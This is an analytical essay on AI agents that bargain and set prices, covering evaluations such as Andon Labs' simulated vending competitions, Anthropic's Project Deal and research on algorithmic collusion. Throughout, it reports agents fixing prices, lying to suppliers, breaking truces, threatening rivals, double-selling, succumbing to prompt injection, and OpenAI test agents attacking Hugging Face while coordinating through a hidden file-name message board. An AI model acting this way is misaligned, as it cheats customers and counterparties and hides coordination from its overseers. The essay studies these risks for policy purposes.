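| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Price-fixing, a lie to a supplier about a cheaper offer, and a plan to make a competitor depend on it for stock |
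| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Invented offers from rival suppliers, price coordination and 11 broken truces |

Anthropic seems to have found a cause of the lies, cartels, threats and unpaid refunds. Anderson reports that the company blamed two kinds of training, one in running businesses and one meant to make Claude resistant to adversarial agents. Anthropic left both out when it trained Opus 4.8, and according to Anderson the behavior disappeared.

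This overstates the improvement. Andon Labs found no lies and no attempts to dominate competitors, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. In one case it made a deal with its competitors and raised the price of its main drinks by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against anyone who broke such a deal. When it refused to collude, it usually cited fear of punishment, whereas older Claude models had more often given ethical reasons.

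The improvement may also have had a drawback. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices roughly twice as high. A model without training against adversarial agents could plausibly be easier to cheat, but these results don't establish the cause. Andon Labs suspects that the model reasoned at such length that it repeatedly had to condense its own notes and lost information. With a lower reasoning setting it did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

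Even with these doubts, the episode is good evidence for making developers responsible. A shopkeeper can tell an agent not to fix prices and a regulator can fine the shopkeeper, but neither can remove a tendency from the model. Anthropic could examine its own training, identify a likely cause and release a model trained without it.

Most of the old behaviour returned in Fable 5, which came out 12 days after Andon Labs published its results on Opus 4.8. In other business simulations, Andon Labs saw Fable 5 form price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have brought back some of the training, or the behaviour may have had another cause. Either way, a customer would have learned little about Fable 5 from a safety case that relied on the fix in Opus 4.8.

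Competition could make such fixes harder to keep if customers prefer whichever agent earns more, as in the bedding negotiation. Opus 4.8 lost to both Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In a later contest, Opus 5, which broke 11 truces, had the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). But misconduct does not always lead to a better result, as Fable 5 started more cartels than any other model and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

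### A truce and a cartel

Mythos 5 made peace in 98% of the software conflicts, and the same model, under the name Fable 5, started every cartel in the five Arena runs that Andon Labs reported. In both settings it was good at reaching agreement with other agents. In the software conflict, agreement ended the damage. In the vending business, it meant that customers paid more. (Claude agents also settled on common prices in a pricing game that Anthropic ran.)

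One ability may explain both results, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show this. According to the system card, Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which explains part but not all of the difference in collusion. Anderson expects a trade-off of this kind, in which training agents to cooperate may encourage collusion and training them to compete may encourage conflict and exploitation. A developer that reports only how often its agents reach agreement has not shown that they are safe, because safety also depends on whom those agreements harm.

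Whether a cartel formed also depended on the other models. When Fable 5 proposed to fix prices, Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted and GPT-5.5 never did. If Fable 5 had been tested with only GPT-5.5, a tester counting cartels would have found none, despite the proposals. If it had been tested with only Opus 4.8, the same proposals could have raised prices across the whole location. Anthropic can reduce how often its model makes such offers, but competitors control how often their models accept them.

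Andon Labs itself points out that five runs are very few. The instructions also put heavy pressure on the agents, and the models often recognised that they were in a simulation. Fable 5 once remarked that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. The results may therefore look worse than they would in a real shop. But Fable 5 had also called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and still proposed a price agreement later in the same run.

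The model would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers pushed it to. Andon Labs suggests that what the model refuses to do may depend on how easily someone would detect the behaviour rather than how much harm it does, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. If that is right, developers' own tests are less reassuring, because they would be best at removing the misconduct that is easiest to see. A quiet agreement on prices between two companies' agents is especially hard for either developer to see, because each has only its own half of the records.

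### What OpenAI's framework covers

These experiments were research or outside tests. The documents in which developers argue that their models are safe enough to release have a narrower scope.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses severe risks. When OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May 2026, it said the document explained how the company's practices fit new laws in California and Europe, and that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

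The framework has four categories of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI grades a model by what it can do on its own or help a person do. It has no separate category for dealings with other companies' agents. Some of these dealings could fall under one of its four categories, but the definitions exclude many others. Manipulation means distorting human behaviour, so lying to another company's agent would not normally count. Loss of control includes acts by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. That might cover an agent that threatened a competitor, but the list does not include price-fixing or breaking a truce.

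The harm must also be severe. OpenAI's definition includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A care home without bedding falls far below that level, as do thousands of small overcharges by agents in separate incidents.

The framework contains something close to a safety case. Before OpenAI accepts a risk, it writes down why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could invalidate that reasoning. A change in how other companies' agents behave could be one of those conditions. OpenAI is free to consider it under the framework, since its assessments can draw on market analyses and on experience with other deployed models.

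OpenAI would update its report on a model after, for example, further training that changes the model's abilities, a change in its use or in how it fits into OpenAI's own systems, or a serious incident. OpenAI's examples don't include a competitor's new release, although one could undermine the assumptions behind OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and a competitor could release several agents in that time.

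eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI tightened the model's isolation, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. These are sensible ways for a developer to contain its own models, but they do little for a customer whose agent is supposed to deal with outsiders.

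### Anthropic's risk reports and system cards

Anthropic divides its safety argument between two kinds of document. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that a system card accompanies each new model and describes how that model changes the company's overall assessment of risk. A risk report comes out less often and covers all of Anthropic's models at the time, along with the measures meant to keep them safe. A risk report could therefore cover harm from interactions between different Claude models, but it would still treat other companies' agents only as part of the models' environment.

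Anthropic does consider some effects on other organisations. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 adds two ways a misaligned model could cause serious harm, by undermining research at other large AI developers or decisions in major governments. In both, the danger comes from Claude, and neither covers a mismatch like the one in the bedding negotiation.

Anderson calls Anthropic's August 2026 risk report generally thoughtful and notes that the company recognises that a model may behave well in most circumstances and badly in a few. But he thinks it underestimates how many copies could go wrong together, for instance because they all work in the same environment or pick up the same bad idea from one another. If so, a safety case showing that no single copy has a lasting harmful goal would miss the danger. This interaction harm is difficult to assess even though one developer could be fully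 responsible for it, since all the agents are its own.

Anthropic tests how Claude treats other agents, but its system cards vary in what they cover. The June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the Arena results, including Andon Labs' least flattering findings. It also has a section on how well groups of agents work together on web research and programming. The July card for Opus 5 also has a section on group work but none on Vending-Bench.

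Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in system cards, apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Opus 5. This was partly wrong, because the June card already had such tests. He was right about these cards on the main point, since the capability tests measure how well agents perform as a team, not how Claude treats an agent that works for someone else.

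The omission in July matters because Andon Labs' findings about Opus 5 were in the press within about ten days of the model's release. Opus 5 had broken 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3. TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 had also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and had later moved towards similar arrangements. Opus 5 had scored better than any earlier Claude model on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and Anthropic called it its most aligned model to date on that measure. The same kind of audit for Mythos 5 had consisted of about 2,900 investigations, in which other models created situations that might provoke bad behaviour and scored the result.

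These findings are compatible because the audit covers a broad range of situations, many about how Claude treats its users, while the Arena puts Claude under one severe kind of pressure. But anyone who read only the audit's summary would have expected Claude to behave better as a competitor. A safety case for a purchasing agent would need evidence from settings more like the Arena.

### How far the developer's knowledge goes

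The argument for making the developer the owner rests on knowledge as well as control over training. An incident at OpenAI shows a strength and a weakness of this argument. According to Anderson, a group of OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They coordinated through a hidden message board made of file names in an internal software store. OpenAI cleared the board away without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. Some justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were doing it.

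The incident shows that a developer can own every agent involved and still not know what they are doing together. OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests, so the incident doesn't show how well the agents could have hidden from normal supervision. OpenAI could still look for a cause in its training afterwards. It believes that teaching agents to work under a coordinating agent had made them more willing to defer to others. An outside investigator could hardly have reached that conclusion without OpenAI's help.

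The developer knows less about dealings with other companies' agents. The Arena suggests that this problem is smaller than it first appears, because Andon Labs was able to put competing models in the same simulation. Anthropic or OpenAI could do the same and learn, for example, how often the other's current model accepts a proposal to fix prices.

Such tests show how the competitor's model behaves, but usually not why, so it is hard to predict what it will do in a new situation. They also don't cover later versions of the model. Acting on the results may be difficult too. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. Another developer that trained its own negotiating agent against Claude might break those terms, even if its only aim was to make the two safer together.

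Developers could agree on a standard that lets them test and train against one another's agents for safety purposes and requires notice before an update that changes how an agent negotiates. OpenAI has said that it will work with other leading laboratories on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Under such a standard, however, several parties would share the work, and no single developer would be responsible for the whole safety argument.

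Another gap is that developers cannot test every instruction a deployer might write. The three agents in Anthropic's experiment fought because somebody had given them incompatible tasks. The agents in the Arena competed under a threat of shutdown that Andon Labs had written into their instructions. Deployers can also connect agents to tools or accounts that the developer never tested.

A developer can tell deployers which assumptions its tests relied on. Anthropic already does this for one hazard. In rare cases, Claude has contacted the authorities or a company's board when it suspected wrongdoing, so Anthropic advises customers not to give it powerful tools in settings where it might come across apparent evidence of serious misconduct. Anthropic could give similar advice about negotiations, for instance by disclosing that it has tested Claude only against certain models and under certain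 instructions. But a deployer could ignore the advice and connect Claude to a market, and Anthropic might learn of it only after something had gone wrong.

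## Agents that bargain for buyers and sellers

A deployer's spending limits and approval rules for an agent protect the user from some losses, whoever is on the other side. They offer less protection when the other side's agent bargains better than the user's, and the user may never notice that they got a worse deal.

### Anthropic's staff market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in the company's San Francisco office, in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on the messaging service Slack, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and swapped them.

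Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and the results of only one determined who got what. In that version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Participants did not know which model they had.

Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20. In one case, the same person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

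Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. These averages cover different goods, and the same-item estimate suggests that the buyer's weaker model explains less than half of the $5.55 difference.

Some participants told their agents to haggle hard, which made no statistically significant difference to whether their goods sold or what they paid as buyers. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices also started about $26 higher, and the remaining effect was not significant once Anthropic adjusted for this. With only 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the choice of model mattered more than the instruction to haggle hard.

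Most people with the weaker agent seem not to have noticed. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and when they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results.

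That split could easily be chance, but it is also consistent with a real preference. With 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus result could be anywhere from about 40% to almost 80%. The fairness ratings are better evidence that people did not notice the price gap. Even Anthropic could estimate the gap only by comparing 782 deals across four versions of the same market, and a shopper who buys one bicycle through one agent has no other deals to compare.

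Other mistakes were obvious. One agent bought its user a snowboard he already owned. He would presumably have refused the purchase if the agent had asked him first. Anthropic says it does not recommend deploying agents without such checks.

### First offers and false claims

Every agent in Project Deal was a Claude model. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested models from several developers. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, reran the same market with different models instead of having the models trade with one another. They simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received priced proposals and paid for one. An order succeeded only if it included everything the customer had asked for, such as a particular dish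 and outdoor seating. The customer's score was the order's value minus its price, and an order that failed had no value.

With a perfect search tool, the best models came close to the highest possible total score. But every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first. A restaurant might therefore gain more from a faster agent than from better food or lower prices.

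Taking the first offer harms customers only if some offers are better than others, and another of the experiments suggests that customers did lose from poor comparison. When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total score fell by 4% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results talked to more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

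The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions by inventing awards and customer reviews, spreading scare stories about competitors, or using prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the agent in the description. These tactics almost never worked on Sonnet 4.5. They mostly failed on GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the strongest prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did much worse, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the cheating business.

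Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the rates are out of date. But relying on a single test could still mislead a deployer. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive, yet in some conditions it accepted the first proposal every time.

### Contracts that lose money

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested negotiations between models from different developers. A seller's agent could supply goods at a cost of 30 a unit, and a buyer's agent could resell them for 60. Only the buyer's agent knew whether demand was high or low. For up to ten rounds, the agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both had instructions to reject any contract that would lose them money. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba.

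When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time. But with the weakest group of models, 19.2% of the negotiations ended in a contract on which one side could expect to lose money, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. In most of these contracts, the buyer's agent agreed to pay more than the goods were likely to earn. A simple calculation before signing would have caught this, and Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check of this kind for weaker models.

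The agents' split of the profit was harder to predict. The table shows the average share that each company's strongest model won, first against a copy of itself and then against the other two companies' strongest models.

| Model | As buyer, against a copy | As buyer, against the others | As seller, against a copy | As seller, against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 38% | 55% | 62% | 43% |
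| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 54% | 67% | 46% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 91% | 60% | 9% | 27% |

A company that tested GPT-5.2 as a seller only against itself would expect it to win 62% of the profit, but it would get 43% against other companies' agents. Liang and Xu therefore advise firms to simulate the exact pairing they plan to use, and to repeat the test when a developer updates its model. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one won a larger share, much as Opus did against Haiku. This did not always hold between models from different companies, so paying for a more capable agent may not get the user a better price.

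Instructions affected the outcome here, unlike in Project Deal. Liang and Xu told each agent how much value a deal would lose each round. Buyers won 71% of the profit when the seller was more impatient and 40% when the buyer was much more impatient. The participants in Project Deal had changed their agents' manner, whereas this instruction changed what the agents were trying to maximise, and both sides knew about it. Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on the split. But all the factors in that comparison together explain only about 15% of the variation, so a deployer that controls the instructions still has limited control over the result.

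### One item, several buyers

In these experiments, the person who loses is usually the one whose agent made a poor deal. An agent can also cause losses for people on the other side, as *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found in a simulated second-hand market. One hundred agents traded for 30 days, then 20 of them were given a different model for another week. The agents had instructions to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully.

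All five models the researchers tested still tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. The agents made 71 such attempts under ordinary instructions and 107 when the researchers added deadlines and targets, such as three sales within five days. They also made about a third more deals under those conditions, which accounts for part of the increase. A shop owner might easily set a sales target like this without expecting it to encourage double-selling.

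Wang and colleagues then told the 20 agents to cheat other traders. Average earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly because agents sold goods they never had. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 55% of sellers' deals were completed sales of items that were unavailable or in worse condition than described. The cheating barely showed in the marketplace's own records, where the share of deals marked as complete fell only from 86% to 83%.

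Inspection would remove nearly all the profit from cheating if buyers spotted every fault and refused the faulty items. When the researchers recalculated earnings on that assumption, honest instructions earned $17.65 a week and dishonest ones $18.18. In reality, buyers would miss some faults, and they cannot inspect goods sent by post before paying. But buyers can give an instruction to inspect before paying without knowing anything about the seller's agent.

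### What a deployer could argue beforehand

Suppose a man wants a second-hand washing machine and tells his agent to spend no more than £400. He could make a fairly strong safety case for part of this task. If the agent pays with a card that has a £400 limit, it cannot spend more, however badly it calculates. Software could also stop it from paying until it has three offers, he has approved one and somebody has seen the machine working. These guarantees hold whichever agent the seller uses, so they avoid the problem in the bedding negotiation, where each safety case relied on a guess about the other side.

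He could also test whether the agent keeps to its instructions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests agents that bargain for a person, including whether they stay within their authority, ask for consent and keep secrets. But the opposing agent in these tests follows a script, and a real one could try something new.

Secrecy matters because an agent's spending limit can weaken its bargaining position. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary. Many revealed them anyway when the seller asked, and some then paid more than the list price. Agents with generous budgets also got smaller discounts, partly because an agent whose budget is below the list price can buy only at a discount. The models tested are old, but a cautious deployer could still set the agent's limit below the card's and have it ask before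 spending more.

A deployer cannot rely on giving its agent more information to protect the user or secure a fair deal either. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a supplier's agent that could see the purchaser's maximum budget took advantage of it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found the opposite with newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, where the better-informed side generally got the smaller share. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason. Its agents accurately worked out what the other side wanted but often failed to use that knowledge, and opening offers largely determined the result.

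The man cannot support the claim that he will pay no more than he would have with a better agent. To do so, he would need to test his agent against the seller's, as Liang and Xu recommend, but he may not know which model the seller uses and cannot see its instructions. Approving the purchase himself would not help much. If his agent finds a working machine within his budget for £380, he will not see that another agent would have got it for £330.

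A person who has to approve every message may also lose some of the benefit of having an agent. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites an experiment in which more than 200 people preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when they let the AI negotiate for them. It makes more sense to ask for approval when the decision depends on something only the person knows, such as whether he already owns a snowboard.

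### A company's sales agent and a consumer's shopping agent

The shop selling the washing machine can gather much better evidence. It may have records of thousands of deals, and it can try two AI models on similar customers and ask the developer for test results. If one model accepts prices £50 lower than the other, the shop will probably find out.

British law also gives the shop a reason to check its agent. The Competition and Markets Authority, which helps enforce consumer law, advises in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is as responsible for an agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The business should test the agent before using it, have people check its work and fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. Fines for breaking consumer law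 can reach 10% of a business's worldwide turnover.

However, the shop has less reason to look for its customers' losses, because some of them are its profits. It may not know that its agent is misleading anyone. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents rewrote the descriptions of software tools they were selling, under instructions that mentioned neither honesty nor competitors. Some models overstated the evidence about ten times as much as others. A shop that chooses the model that sells best could unintentionally choose the one that exaggerates most.

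The CMA guidance covers exaggeration, because a business must not mislead its customers, but it does not limit the price that a truthful sales agent may get by bargaining well. It also does not require shoppers to test their own agents, which would be unrealistic. A company that supplies a shopping agent has duties to the shopper. In the guidance's example of a deal-finding service, the company must disclose how much of the market its agent has searched and any links with suppliers. The man with the washing machine could then learn that his agent had looked at only three shops, but not that it had bargained badly with all of them.

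Zhu and colleagues warn that shoppers may come to rely on small models that run on their phones while large merchants use powerful ones in data centres. In their tests, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. Sellers with weaker models did worse, earning 7% to 14% less. If this pattern held for newer models, consumers might lose more when selling a car than when buying one.

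### When a bad bargain becomes a safety failure

One possible objection is that experienced buyers have always got better prices than beginners, and nobody demands a safety case from a good haggler. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether unequal agents are worse than the inequalities people already face, and argues that agents could reduce other inequalities, such as the power of online platforms over their users. Project Deal doesn't settle the question, because it had no comparison group of people haggling for themselves. People whose agent was Haiku did worse than people whose agent was Opus, but they may have done better than they would have alone.

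The objection does not apply to everything in these experiments. Selling a washing machine that does not exist, promising one machine to two people, or signing a contract the user told the agent to reject would be wrong in an ordinary market too. Even one such deal is a failure, and the deployer should have to argue beforehand that its agent will not make one.

One shopper paying $2.45 too much in an honest deal is not a safety failure, but the loss is more serious if it is hidden. Normally, a customer who keeps getting bad prices can complain or switch agents. Participants in Project Deal, however, rated the weaker agent's deals as fair as the stronger agent's, and cancellation periods and dispute procedures don't help people who do not know they have lost anything.

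Shoppers also rarely know what other customers paid for ordinary purchases, but some do well on one purchase and badly on the next. A model with a consistent weakness costs its users money every time, so their losses do not average out. Because the same model may bargain for millions of people, even a small weakness can cost them a lot in total. A loss of $2.45 on each of ten million purchases would cost shoppers $24.5 million, though no single loss would be large enough to be worth a complaint.

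I think a hidden, consistent loss across many users is enough to require a safety argument from someone, even if every message between the agents was truthful.

The problem is even more serious if users cannot choose a better agent. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that access to a good model is not enough, because a working agent also needs software and connections that only a few companies supply. Someone whose phone supports only one shopping agent, or who cannot afford a better one, cannot act on a warning.

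The man buying the washing machine cannot make this argument, because the evidence is in other people's purchases. The company that supplies his agent could compare prices across all its users, and a marketplace could compare agents from different suppliers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two remedies that others have proposed: a basic level of service for everyone, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials could hurt shoppers with weak agents if the shops with the strongest agents also have the lowest prices, because those shoppers could no longer buy from them.

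## Pricing software that keeps prices high without an agreement

A shopper whose agent bargains badly has a reason to want evidence about the agent, even if she cannot gather it herself. Pricing agents that belong to competing sellers are a harder case, because every firm that runs one earns more if the agents stop undercutting one another. The customers pay the higher prices and run no agent, so the deployers are left to argue about whether the market is safe, and a deployer that did so honestly would be arguing against its own profits.

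Economists call this algorithmic collusion, meaning that learning programs arrive at prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to.

### How a program learns to stop undercutting

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each sells 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre and earns €100 an hour. If the north station cuts its price by 2 cents a litre, it attracts half of the south station's customers and earns 8 cents a litre on 1,500 litres, or €120. The south station sells only 500 litres and earns €50. If it then matches the cut, both stations sell 1,000 litres again and earn €80 each.

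Now each owner uses a program that learns to set prices by trial and error. It tries different prices, records the resulting profits, and increasingly chooses the prices that have earned the most.

1. The north program tries a cut and earns €120 instead of €100.
2. The south program, down to €50, tries several responses and finds that matching brings in €80.
3. After enough repetitions, the south program matches every cut almost at once, so the north program's cuts lead to €80 rather than €120.
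4. The north program's estimate of what a cut earns falls below €100, and it stops cutting. The south program learns the same lesson from its own cuts.

Without matching, the stations would have kept cutting prices until the margin fell to 6 cents, where a further cut gains nothing. Drivers therefore pay 4 cents a litre more than under ordinary competition, although the owners have never communicated.

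The programs have to give enough weight to later profits. Let *δ* be the value of a euro earned next hour compared with a euro earned now. If the south station takes an hour to match and the lower price then lasts, the north station does at least as well by leaving its price alone when

100 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 120 + 80*δ* / (1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. A program that looks only at the current hour will always cut.

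A price cut also earns less when a rival matches it quickly. If the south station's owner checks prices every ten hours, a cut earns the north station an extra €200 before anyone responds. If software matches the cut within six minutes, it earns €2. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) gives this as a reason why algorithms may help firms keep prices high. Each station has good reason to buy software that responds quickly, and that software removes the other station's reason to cut its price.

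### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect in Germany, where petrol stations report their prices to a public authority. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017, but no record showed which stations had bought it, so they searched for sudden changes in four measures of each station's behaviour: how often it changed prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

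Stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins anyway, for instance because they had better managers. To isolate the software's effect, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that headquarters was supporting the purchase. Such support could lead a station to adopt for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the pricing software. Software that merely forecast demand better should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors, so this pattern suggests that competition had weakened.

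In a summary published before the paper appeared, Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the paper, put the rise in margins at almost 40% where all the local stations had adopted the software, compared with markets where none had. The paper's published abstract gives no percentage, and MSI's (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov gives 30%. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, a 30% rise is 3 cents and a rise of almost 40% is almost 4 cents.

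Once all the local stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits the matching in the example. However, the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour, and they know of no direct evidence that any brand or software company acted anticompetitively. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same program, which greatly affects who could be held responsible for the result.

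### Language models that set prices

Laboratory evidence on whether older pricing programs learn to collude is mixed. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite a re-examination of the best-known experiment, which concluded that the experiment's simulations did not show that such programs systematically learn to collude. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that most standard learning programs selling identical goods settled near the competitive price, though those that learned only from their own profits typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to do so.

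A language model can start setting prices without this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it avoid price wars or punish a competitor. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

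Prices rose above the competitive level under both instructions tested, one stressing profit and the other noting that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher under the first, and the two firms together made nearly as much profit as a monopolist would have. A shopkeeper could choose either wording without suspecting that it mattered. Fish and colleagues have since found that their results also hold for GPT-5.2.

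Some of the agents' notes included warnings against starting a price war. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars, so the notes alone are weak evidence. The researchers also rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that concern about price wars can keep prices up.

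Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls both outcomes collusion, but the evidence is weaker for the second, because sellers with identical costs may also charge identical prices when they compete hard, and Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above cost.

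### Markets that mix developers

Each of these agents ran on the same model as its competitors. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put cheap models from four developers into markets with four sellers and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price a cartel would choose was 2.05. In the table, 0% means the sellers earned competitive profits, and 100% means they earned as much as a cartel would.

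| Models used by the four sellers | Share of the cartel's extra profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
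| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT result shows why a test should look at prices as well as profits. Those sellers charged so much that customers stayed away, so they earned little, and a regulator who checked only for excess profit would have found no problem in the market with the highest prices.

DeepSeek sellers did not keep prices very high among themselves, but they did alongside Gemini. Gemini always opened at 3.00, and its prices stopped falling early, at a high level. A shop that had tested its DeepSeek agent only against copies of itself would have had little warning of this. Prices in the market with one model from each developer came close to competitive levels, so variety can help, but mixed markets overall were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. The evidence for most individual combinations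 is weak after correcting for the number of comparisons, and more capable models may behave differently.

Other experiments have found conditions under which collusion weakens. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. It was 36% with three sellers but only 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

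How a firm sets up a model to choose prices also affects whether those prices stay high. When Bichler and colleagues had models choose one price each round after reading the full price history, prices could stay high. Copies that instead set probabilities for a range of prices every 25 rounds, using a summary of their past profits, moved towards competitive prices. A developer's test of the model would therefore not show whether prices would stay high once a firm used it, even if the developer knew which competitors the model would face.

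### Why the law usually needs an agreement

Competition law in most countries forbids competitors to agree on prices. Clark and Ershov explain that competitors who reach high prices without communicating would not normally break the law merely by adopting pricing software. Anthropic's private channel contained an agreement in words, though between agents rather than people. The two petrol stations left no comparable evidence of an agreement.

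American courts call the stations' behaviour tacit collusion, and the Supreme Court has said it is not in itself illegal. Prosecutors need further evidence that the firms did not act independently. As Hartline and colleagues recount, Stephen Breyer gave a practical reason for this in a 1988 judgment, before he joined the Supreme Court. He thought such pricing was undesirable, but could not see how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions.

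*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerated tacit collusion partly because people find it hard to sustain, and that AI agents remove this difficulty. The argument is more convincing for a market with many sellers than for two petrol stations, which are a textbook example of people sustaining tacit collusion without software.

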